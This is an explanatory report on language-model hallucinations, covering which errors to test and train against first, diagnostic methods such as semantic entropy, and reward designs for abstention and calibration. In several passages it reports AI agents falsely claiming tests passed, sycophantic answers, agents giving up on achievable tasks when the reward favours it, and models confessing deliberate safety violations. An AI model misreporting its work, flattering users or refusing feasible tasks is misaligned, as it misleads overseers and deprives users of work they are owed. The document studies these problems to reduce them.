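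For an agent that installs packages and runs tests by itself, false reports of its own work should still be the first priority, because a false claim that the tests passed would hide every error in the table that a test would expose. Invented packages are a close second, because no programmer sees the package's name before the agent installs it.

### Public information: old facts and missing exceptions

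In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of a new benchmark. Researchers asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and staff scored the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026).

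Many answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. This supports the earlier conclusion that famous misconceptions are no longer a leading problem, though there were only 22 questions, all about Britain.

The errors were mostly of other kinds. TRT Haber gives several examples:

- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
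- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as a current weekly payment to asylum seekers. The government had replaced that rate with £9.95 in June 2025.
- Several chatbots gave 2025 on some days and 2022 on others as the year England last won a major football tournament. The women's team won in 2025.
- On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 people had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026.

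The last answer is a processing error. Gemini apparently subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to 1 August. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes people who arrived on 1 August. A reader would be unlikely to notice the error, because the number is close to the true one and comes from real statistics.

Full Fact also found that several chatbots gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Such an answer can be true for most people who ask but false for someone in Wales, who has little reason to suspect an exception.

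Developers of chatbots that answer questions about rules and entitlements should tackle outdated facts and missing exceptions first. TRT Haber reports that Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, has called on developers to have their models check live official sources for facts that change. Checking these sources is a better remedy than training a model to abstain, since the correct answer is usually on a government website. The football example shows that a test should ask each question on several days, because a chatbot's answer could be right one day and wrong the next.

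Guesses about less common situations come second. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared models' answers to more than 22,000 prompts about public services with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026) reports that many answers were correct, but that quality varied, especially for specialised questions, and the models rarely answered that they didn't know. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrongly answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Someone who believed this could pay for an unnecessary court case.

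### Public information: false claims and misidentified images

Chatbots also make mistakes about news and viral posts. In another project, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation, on subjects that included AI-generated images and wars. Because the researchers chose fake or false material, the results don't show how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong.

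Repeating a circulating claim and misidentifying an image can look the same to a user, but they need different fixes. Suppose a photograph of an old flood spreads online with a caption saying it shows yesterday's storm, and a chatbot confirms the caption. The chatbot may have repeated posts it found by searching, in which case choosing better sources would help. Or it may have guessed from the picture's appearance, in which case it needs to trace where the image first appeared or say it can't tell. A tester can separate the two by removing the caption and turning off search. If the chatbot still gets the image wrong, copying isn't the only cause.

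The chatbots Full Fact tested gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles on the claims. The later errors are more clearly the fault of the system, because a correction was available by then, whereas earlier there may have been no reliable one to find.

The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. If that is right, readers can't rely on an answer's presentation to decide when to check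 it.

For questions about viral content, misidentified images are probably the better first target, because most people would find it harder to trace a photograph's source than to look up a written claim. Copied falsehoods come second, unless they are much more common in a particular product. Both matter most in the first hours of a story, when false claims spread fastest and few people have had time to check them.

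### Fiction and brainstorming

Fiction is meant to be invented, so a made-up town in a novel isn't a hallucination, since the model doesn't present it as fact. It is more annoying for a writer when the model contradicts the existing draft, for example by bringing back a dead character. This is an unfaithful answer, and the writer will probably catch it on rereading. False historical details come second, and matter only to a writer who wants them to be accurate.

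A model used for brainstorming should have a low confidence threshold. If a bad suggestion does only a tenth as much harm as a good one does good, then L, the ratio of harm to benefit, is 0.1, and the formula L/(1 + L) gives a threshold of about 9%. A model trained to answer only above 50% confidence would withhold many useful ideas. The error that matters is a false claim about the real world attached to an idea, for example that a company has already tried it successfully. People may take that as evidence and stop treating the idea as a guess.

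The table gives the order for each use, assuming a current chat model with ordinary post-training.

| Use | First priority | Second priority | Who might catch the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice to the public | Dangerous false beliefs, including the user's own | Guesses about obscure drugs and conditions | A doctor or pharmacist, if the user asks one |
| Clinical notes | Additions to the record and reversals of it | Omissions | The doctor who was present |
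| Legal work with a general chatbot | Invented cases | Misdescribed cases and false quotations | The other side or the judge, after filing |
| Legal tools that search | Misdescribed cases and false quotations | Invented references | A lawyer who reads the decision |
| Coding assistant | Invented package names | Code that runs but gives wrong results | An automatic package check |
| Coding agent | False reports of tests and actions | Invented package names | A program that compares the report with the log |
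| Public services and civic rules | Outdated facts and missing exceptions | Guesses about uncommon situations | Someone who checks the official website |
| News and viral content | Misidentified images | Falsehoods copied from other pages | A fact-checker, often too late |
| Fiction | Contradictions of the writer's draft | False historical details, if accuracy matters | The writer |
| Brainstorming | False claims of fact attached to ideas | Too much caution | Someone who researches the idea |

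## How can an evaluator find out which errors to test for first?

To set priorities, an evaluator has to sort a sample of a model's errors by cause, because the overall hallucination rate doesn't show which fix would help most. Suppose two models each give false answers to 10% of a company's questions, but one mostly makes up answers when it doesn't know them and the other mostly misreports the documents it receives. Training the models to say when they don't know would help the first far more than the second.

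Researchers seldom do this. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that most measured a single error rate. The study also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should separate confident errors from answers that express uncertainty, though only four had done so in their own work.

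The procedure below starts with real questions from the product and answers that a person has confirmed to be false. Four tests then narrow down the cause.

### Step 1: ask the same question many times

The evaluator asks the same question roughly ten times, each in a new conversation, with some randomness in the model's word choice. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time is probably guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. If the wrong answer stays the same, the model has more likely learned it.

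Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so comparing the exact text would exaggerate the variation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured variation in meaning instead. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the *semantic entropy* is:

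SE = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they give ten different birthdays, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. If seven answers agree and the other three agree on a different one, it is 0.61.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on the exact wording. The models, such as LLaMA 2, are now old.

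Semantic entropy misses falsehoods that a model repeats consistently. A model that always says a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck has an entropy of 0, and so does a model that always correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with errors of this kind.

Imitative falsehoods don't always give a low entropy, either. If a model mentions bad luck in six answers and broken glass in four, the entropy is 0.67. The evaluator should therefore read the wrong answers as well as calculate the entropy. Here all six wrong answers agree, whereas guessed birthdays would differ.

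The method can also group answers incorrectly. When asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups, which made the model appear uncertain about a date it had got right.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation for a product that checks every answer, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate semantic entropy with less. But an audit of 100 errors needs only 1,000 extra answers, at ten attempts per question.

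### Step 2: look for the false answer in public text

If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, the evaluator searches for pages that state it and pages that give the right one. If many independent pages stated the wrong answer before the model's training ended, the error is probably an imitative falsehood. If those pages were correct at the time, the model has instead learned an outdated fact.

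Counting search results isn't enough, because pages that debunk a myth also contain its wording, and newer pages may have copied the claim from a chatbot. Finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding many pages, since the training text may include books or deleted pages that a search engine can't find.

Asking other models is a poor substitute for this search, because different models can produce the same guess, as the models in Churilov's study did with invented package names.

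A stable wrong answer that does not appear in public text may be a processing error or a guess to which the model assigns a high probability. Redoing the calculation sometimes shows which it is, as it did with Gemini's figure for small-boat arrivals.

### Step 3: supply the correct source

The evaluator then gives the model a passage that contains the right answer and asks again. If the model now answers correctly, it either lacked the fact or had learned a false one. If it still answers incorrectly, it probably has trouble reading the passage or working out the answer.

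Most errors on simple questions should disappear when the model is given the relevant passage. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that came with some of their questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. A long document like those the product will handle is a harder and more useful test. When a search-assisted model makes an error, the evaluator should also check whether it had already found a suitable page, because if it had, the problem was in reading the page rather than in the search.

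Someone needs to confirm that the passage answers the question. Kim and colleagues found that methods that add outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the errors that had persisted however the question was worded. They suggest that success depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact.

### Step 4: reword the question

A model can get a fact wrong even when it has learned it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small models each question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if all six were wrong. Then they changed the text before the known questions.

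When shown three false question-and-answer pairs, the models got 11% to 24% of the known questions wrong. They got 4% to 12% wrong when told to be accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. The instruction may not have caused these errors, because the new prompt also had one sample question instead of three.

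Whether the model knows the fact affects which remedy works. Asking the model to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but about 1% to 3% of those on unknown facts. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference when they shifted a model's internal values toward those typical of correct answers. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of those on unknown facts. They also found that models sometimes made errors with high confidence despite knowing the right answer. Step 1 would tend to miss these errors because the answer seldom changes.

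If an error disappears when the evaluator rewords the question, it could be a processing error, or sycophancy if the original wording suggested a false answer. It could also be an imitative falsehood, because a model can learn both a myth and its correction. Rewording shows what the model can recall, so it is more useful for choosing a remedy than for finding where a falsehood came from.

About ten rewordings of a question seem to be enough. Kim and colleagues tried up to 30, along with different instructions and levels of randomness. Ten gave largely the same classifications as the full set. For 62% of the questions that two small models first got wrong, at least one variation produced the right answer.

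They count a single right answer as evidence of knowledge, which is too generous. A model that picks at random from five plausible answers has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being right at least once in ten attempts. It would be safer to require the right answer in most of the rewordings, and to class a question with only one or two right answers as unclear.

The table combines the four steps. Real errors won't always fit one row.

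| Repeated answers | Public text | With the correct source | Other wordings | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in different ways | The false answers are rare | Right | Mostly wrong | Knowledge gap |
| The same false answer recurs | The false answer is common | Usually right | Wrong or mixed | Imitative falsehood |
| Varied or stable | The false answer is rare | May still be wrong | May be right | Processing error |
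| Often stable | Not relevant | Contradicts or goes beyond the source | May still be wrong | Unfaithful answer |

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, while Kim and colleagues use it for confident errors that persist under every rewording. An evaluator therefore can't compare the confabulation rates in the two papers.

### How well do the signals work?

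Repeated sampling is good at finding gaps in a model's knowledge but poor at finding unfaithful answers. Hajji and colleagues compared methods on six open models, and semantic entropy, a repeated-sampling method, did best on questions the models had to answer from memory. But when they gave Qwen2.5-7B passages that contradicted themselves, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model probably misread a passage in much the same way each time.

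A measure based on *attention*, the weight a model gives to each part of the text as it writes, scored 0.72 on the same passages. Hajji and colleagues adjusted a setting in the method to do well on the benchmarks they reported, so some of this advantage may not carry over to other documents. An evaluator also needs access to the model's internal workings to measure attention. Anyone without that access can compare the answer with the document directly.

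Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three older models. Most measures were moderately or strongly informative on short questions about Wikipedia topics, but they were often close to chance on answers based on supplied documents. For one model, the best signal on those documents was answer length, with an AUROC of 0.75. That model hallucinated in 27% of its shortest answers and 85% of its longest, and a longer answer gives a model more chances to add something false.

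A measure that did well on one task often did badly on another, so an evaluator should try it on a few dozen checked answers from the product before relying on it.

Detectors can also look better than they are by flagging answers that already admit uncertainty. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the uncertainty-based detectors missed about 23% of these answers, but 34% to 36% of confident errors. An evaluator should therefore count admissions of uncertainty separately, especially since a reader who sees "I'm not sure" has already been warned.

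### What HalluLens tests

HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, is a ready-made way to begin testing what a model does from memory. It has three new tasks:

- *PreciseWikiQA* asks short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia pages.
- *LongWiki* asks for long answers, then checks each claim against Wikipedia.
- *NonExistentRefusal* asks about invented things, to see whether the model accepts that they exist.

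Evaluators can generate new questions so that the answers are less likely to have been in a model's training data. Wikipedia is a reasonable stand-in for text in the training data, though the model may not have retained that text.

The LongWiki score rewards quantity as well as accuracy. It combines precision (P), the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, with recall (R), the number of supported claims as a share of a quota, in the formula 2PR/(P + R). Agnimo and colleagues use a quota of 32. An answer with eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. An answer with 40 claims, 24 of them supported, scores 0.67 despite its 16 unsupported claims. Precision alone is therefore a better measure of hallucination on this task.

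Like any test made up only of invented names, NonExistentRefusal may make a model look more cautious than it is. None of the three tasks targets popular misconceptions or false reports by agents. HalluLens relies on existing tests for errors in using documents.

### How many errors does an audit need?

If an evaluator sorts 100 randomly chosen errors and finds that 30 are imitative falsehoods, Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40% for their true share.

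If an audit of 100 errors finds 40 knowledge gaps and 30 errors of another kind, it doesn't show that gaps are more common, because the difference of 10 percentage points is within the margin of error of about 16. With the same shares, the audit would need around 270 errors for the difference to exceed the margin. A split of 50 to 30 would be enough with 100 errors, because the difference of 20 points exceeds a margin of about 17. Small audits can only detect large differences, but a larger audit is worthwhile only if it could change the order of priorities.

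Finding 100 errors can be the harder part. If 5% of a product's answers are false, someone has to check about 2,000 answers to find that many. Even if none of the 100 errors is of a particular kind, such as an invented drug dose, that kind could still make up about 3% of all errors, so rare but dangerous errors need their own test questions.

### Can an automatic judge do the checking?

Automatic judges are fairly reliable for short answers with a known reference. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched the reference. They checked 40 answers that this rule had marked as hallucinations and found only one that was essentially right. With a sample this small, the true share of marked answers that were right could be as high as 13%. The rule would be much less reliable for full sentences.

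Agnimo and colleagues compared two language models as judges of the HalluLens tasks. The judges agreed closely on short answers and on questions about invented things. On LongWiki, where answers are long and harder to judge, the Qwen judge marked fewer answers as hallucinated than the Llama judge did, though the two ranked the answers similarly. An evaluator can therefore use either judge to compare models, but shouldn't compare a hallucination rate from one judge with a rate from the other.

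Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Giving them a trustworthy reference reduces this risk.

Even a good judge can distort a sample of errors. Suppose 10% of answers are false, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the true answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 90 false ones and 45 true ones, so a third of the answers it flags are true. A person should confirm each flagged answer before sorting it, and also read a sample of the answers the judge passed.

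### A minimal set of tests for each class of model

An evaluator with little time can start with two tests, chosen according to the errors that usually dominate in that class.

| Class | Test first | Test second | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Repeated sampling on facts from the intended field | Misconceptions in that field | Gaps can occur in almost any subject, while misconceptions cover fewer |
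| Small | Hard questions, counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions | The same questions with a correct source | Willingness to guess varies enormously, and the second test shows whether search would help |
| Instruction-tuned | Neutral questions, counted in the same way | The questions it got right, with a false belief attached | Sycophancy only shows up on questions the model can otherwise answer |
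| Reasoning | Questions about obscure facts, including some with no answer it could find | Problems with a false premise | Reasoning prevents many processing errors, but not guesses |
| Search-assisted | Each claim against the page it cites, over several turns | Questions for which a search returns false or satirical pages | Unsupported claims are more common than invented references, at least on research questions |
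| Agent | Impossible tasks, comparing the final report with the log | Each claim against the files and pages it used | A false report can hide every other error, and the log makes it cheap to detect |

Questions for a base model should be written as text to continue. For the other classes, the instructions should match those in the finished product, because asking a model to admit uncertainty can change the results.

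The intended use can override this order. A health service, for example, may need to begin with dangerous false beliefs.

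## Which errors should training target first?

For most chat models, training should first target guesses about facts the model never learned. Developers can cut these errors by more than half with a modest loss of correct answers, and the errors decline more slowly than others as models improve. But each training method addresses one cause of error, and some make other errors worse.

### Rewarding a model for admitting it doesn't know

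Kalai and colleagues blame grading for much of the guessing. One way to test this directly is to train the same model under different grading rules, and Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did almost exactly that in *TruthRL*. One rule gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know", which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

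Their training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes a model's answers more likely if they score above the average of its answers to the same question, and less likely if they score below it. Suppose a model answers a question twice, once wrongly and once with "I don't know". Under a rule that gives both answers −1, neither beats the average, so the model learns nothing. Under a rule that gives the wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, the average is −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to say "I don't know".

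The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions that it answered from memory. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Chance that a definite answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Examples of correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Examples, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
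| Reward for accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Reward that favours abstaining over errors | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

With the accuracy reward, Llama stopped abstaining and gave wrong answers to 63% of the questions, three times as many as with the other reward. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. These results are good evidence that rewards can cause guessing, at least in small models, but they don't test the other half of Kalai and colleagues' argument, that public leaderboards lead developers to choose such rewards.

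The drop in right answers from 32.1% to 31.0% understates the loss from abstention training, because the same amount of training with the accuracy reward could have raised them to 36.7%. Compared with the accuracy reward, the abstention reward produced 16% fewer right answers and 68% fewer wrong ones. By the scoring formula used earlier, the abstention reward is the better choice for anyone whose confidence threshold is above about 12%.

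The loss of right answers can be greater on hard questions. On the hardest of the four sets, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its right answers also fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

### When a model learns to refuse too much

Training a model on written examples of "I don't know" worked less well. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the correct response. Llama then abstained on nearly half the test questions, but its definite answers were no more likely to be right than before, so it had not become better at choosing which questions to refuse. Qwen chose better after the same training, but gave only about half as many right answers as it did with the abstention reward.

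Rewards can also teach a model to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes models that do this early in training and never recover. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". The abstention gets a large advantage, even if a little more training would have helped the model find the answer. Once all eight attempts are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so none has an advantage and the model stops learning from that question.

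A smaller penalty wouldn't prevent this. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, "I don't know" gets the same advantage in this group whether a wrong answer loses 9 points or 0.1. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. That complicates the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, in which the penalty is supposed to determine how cautious the model is.

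*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to their proposal. The models that Wei and colleagues trained kept answering, so collapse is a risk rather than a certainty.

One possible safeguard is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search, sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. If a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when p is below 50%. The method also lowers this reward when the model abstains more often than expected, and raises it when the model abstains too rarely. This makes sense, but it relies on a good estimate of p, which can go out of date as the model learns.

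### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could instead answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is:

c − (q − c)²

A right answer given with 80% confidence gets a reward of 0.96, and a wrong one gets −0.64. If the model has probability p of being right, it maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of p².

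This reward rises with p, so the model can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, as it could under a reward for calibration alone. But p² rises very slowly near zero. Raising the chance of being right from 1% to 5% adds only 0.0024 points, so the reward gives little incentive to improve on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. This may be why *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* argues for giving correctness more weight than calibration.

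Damani and colleagues trained the model on questions that came with several paragraphs of text. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

| Reward | Right, similar questions | Calibration error | Right, other sets | Calibration error |
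|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on similar questions and did not lower it on the other sets. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. When Damani and colleagues just told the accuracy-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, the calibration error on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

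The training also made answers longer, at about 249 *tokens* (chunks of text) each instead of 92. Leaving out the written analysis of uncertainty reduced this to 113, with a calibration error of 0.09. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, the researchers first trained the model on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This improved calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, from the base model's 47.8%. Training without the examples gave 50.9%.

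The model still gives about as many wrong answers, so a product has to use the stated confidence, for example by hiding answers below 80%. This would have a limited effect, because the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.69 on similar questions and 0.68 on the others, compared with 0.50 for the accuracy-trained model.

### Misconceptions need a different remedy

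GRPO can't correct a misconception that a model always repeats. If all eight attempts give the same popular myth, they all earn −1 and none has an advantage over the others. The confidence reward could still teach the model to doubt the myth, though not what the right answer is, because a wrong answer loses 0.49 points when stated with 70% confidence and 0.81 when stated with 90%.

Developers can instead change the training text. In the earlier broken-mirror example, passages about bad luck outnumbered passages about broken glass by 60 to 40. Removing just over a third of the bad-luck passages would make broken glass the more likely answer, and so would giving the broken-glass passages a little over 1.5 times their normal weight. But a filter that looked for the wording of the myth would also remove passages that debunk it.

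The evidence for filtering training text is weak because Gopher, which used more heavily filtered text, wasn't a controlled test. Better evidence from Anthropic's early models supports post-training instead. Developers in a specialised field could therefore collect its common false beliefs and write examples that correct them, provided the model has already learned the correct facts.

### Why teaching new facts can backfire

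*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested what happens when post-training examples contain facts a model doesn't know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that fitted its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate increased linearly.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations from later research. One is that a trained model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses it saw for unfamiliar examples, so it will answer confidently if those responses were all confident. The other is that the names and other answers it has just learned become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

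The experiments by Wei and colleagues show how damaging this kind of training can still be. When they trained Llama on the correct answer to every question, whether it knew the answer or not, wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. About 15 points of that rise came from questions it had previously declined, and the other 7 from questions it had previously got right. [That split assumes no other changes between the categories.]

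Unfamiliar facts may not be the only cause, because the examples also gave answers without reasoning. Wei and colleagues instead used the model's own successful reasoning as examples, and "I don't know" for questions it had never answered correctly. The model kept nearly all its right answers and gave wrong answers to 56.8% of the questions. This avoided most of the damage but didn't reduce guessing.

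Developers should be wary of using a small set of post-training examples to fill gaps in a model's knowledge. A search engine or a supplied document is a safer source of new facts.

### Training models to use sources

Rewards also work when a model has documents. When Wei and colleagues gave Llama retrieved documents, training with the abstention reward cut its wrong answers from 54.1% of questions to 18.8% and raised its right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%. The accuracy reward raised right answers further, to 52.2%.

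But neither reward trains faithfulness directly, because the grader compares the answer with a reference, not with the documents. A model that ignores the documents and answers correctly from memory gets full marks. Removing necessary paragraphs, as Damani and colleagues did, helps because a model that claims confidence without evidence then tends to lose points.

For long answers, a developer could give 1 point for each claim that the source supports and deduct L points for each one it doesn't. The model would gain from including a claim only if the chance that the source supported it was above L/(1 + L), the same threshold as for a short answer. Rewarding only the percentage of supported claims would encourage very short answers, and rewarding only their number would encourage padding. OpenAI's models have improved at long answers, but comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3 doesn't show how much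 any one reward contributed.

Training a model to follow its sources more strictly is risky because sources can be false. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* describes a test by the BBC journalist Thomas Germain, who published a page ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and citing a championship that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Claude did not. If training rewarded only faithfulness to sources, the systems that repeated the claim would receive the highest reward. The training set should therefore include unreliable and contradictory pages, and training should reward the model for pointing out the problem.

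Simply making models trust search more, or less, wouldn't solve everything. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that when agents found relevant evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. But when researchers removed the documents that supported the right answers, the agents did worse than with no search at all. MiniMax M2.5, for example, scored 44.5% from memory and 8.0% with the incomplete search engine. The agents gave too little weight to evidence they found and too much to finding none, though some may have reasonably declined to answer without support.

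### Training agents to report failure

Rewarding a model for admitting that it couldn't complete a task worked well for gpt-5-thinking, although the evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests.

This kind of honesty may not carry over to facts. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite an experiment in which training models to confess to deliberate safety violations didn't transfer to hallucinations. They suggest that a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of. An agent that skipped a test usually has a record of what it did, but a model that invents a birthday may have nothing to check it against.

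The reward for admitting failure also has to be fairly low. If admitting failure earns half a point and completing the task earns one, an agent scores best by giving up on any task it has less than a 50% chance of completing. Developers should include tasks that look impossible but aren't, and measure how often the agent gives up on them.

### Which errors shrink anyway?

Effort spent training against errors that would soon disappear anyway is partly wasted. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 large and small models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less remained.

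The analysis, a blog post without peer review, classed 22 findings as expired, 17 as weakened, 8 as persisting and 3 as stronger. The expired findings had lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature.

| Error | Result by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting letters; arithmetic in unusual number systems | Expired |
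| Missing facts in the middle of long texts | Expired |
| Inventing citations | Expired |
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | Expired |
| Questions that combine two facts | Weakened |
| Invented package names | Weakened |
| Hallucinations in niche subjects | Weakened |
| Praise that follows the user's preference | Strengthened |

This result is close to what Kalai and colleagues would predict. They argue that errors in things with consistent patterns, such as spelling, disappear as models grow, while rare and arbitrary facts remain hard. Letter counting and arithmetic follow rules, but details in niche subjects often don't.

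Targeted work may explain why errors disappeared, since developers are most likely to know about and fix widely cited weaknesses. Information for Practice's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*, an extract from Nature, notes that OpenAI announced fewer fake citations and fewer false claims of completed tasks when it released GPT-5. An "expired" error can still be common in some models, because the classification depends on the overall trend.

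In the original experiment on invented references, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote short literature reviews, and 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that they rarely invent references. But a model writing a review can choose well-known papers. HalluHard also includes questions about obscure papers, and Claude Opus 4.5 without search often gave bad references on those. Opus 4.5 is older than GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet 5.5, so the difference could come from the questions, from progress since then, or both.

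The rate of invented references in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. This doesn't contradict Queen and Zou, because many more researchers now use language models, some of them old ones. If the error rate fell by three-quarters but people used models for fifty times as many references, the number of invented references would still rise more than twelvefold.

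Models have become more likely to fit their praise to a user's stated preference but much less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, so press reports that they increasingly agree with users are also too broad. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) likewise found less sycophancy in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o. It also found that one model's behaviour reversed within two months although its name stayed the same, so a developer shouldn't assume that an error is gone for good.

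### Change the scoring, add knowledge or train honesty?

Kalai and colleagues would first change how mainstream benchmarks are scored. The experiment by Wei and colleagues supports their view that scoring matters, because changing the reward greatly changed how often the same model guessed. But developers can change their own rewards without waiting for benchmarks to change. Leading models in the same rankings differ widely in how often they guess, so developers evidently have considerable choice already.

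Starting with knowledge and search makes the most sense where reliable documents exist. OpenScholar, an open model for reviewing scientific literature, cites papers about as accurately as human experts, according to Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026). In the same study, GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations, though it was already an old model by then. Search doesn't help when the relevant pages are false or don't exist, and an agent may ignore good evidence that it finds.

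Yona and colleagues argue that most past progress on factual questions came from models learning more facts rather than getting better at recognising what they don't know. But at least one recent model, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, improved on o4-mini mainly by guessing less.

They nevertheless favour honesty about uncertainty, because they doubt that models can tell right answers from wrong ones well enough to abstain without losing many right answers. They simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and had a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.71). To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to discard about 28%, and the loss was negligible only at 0.95 or above.

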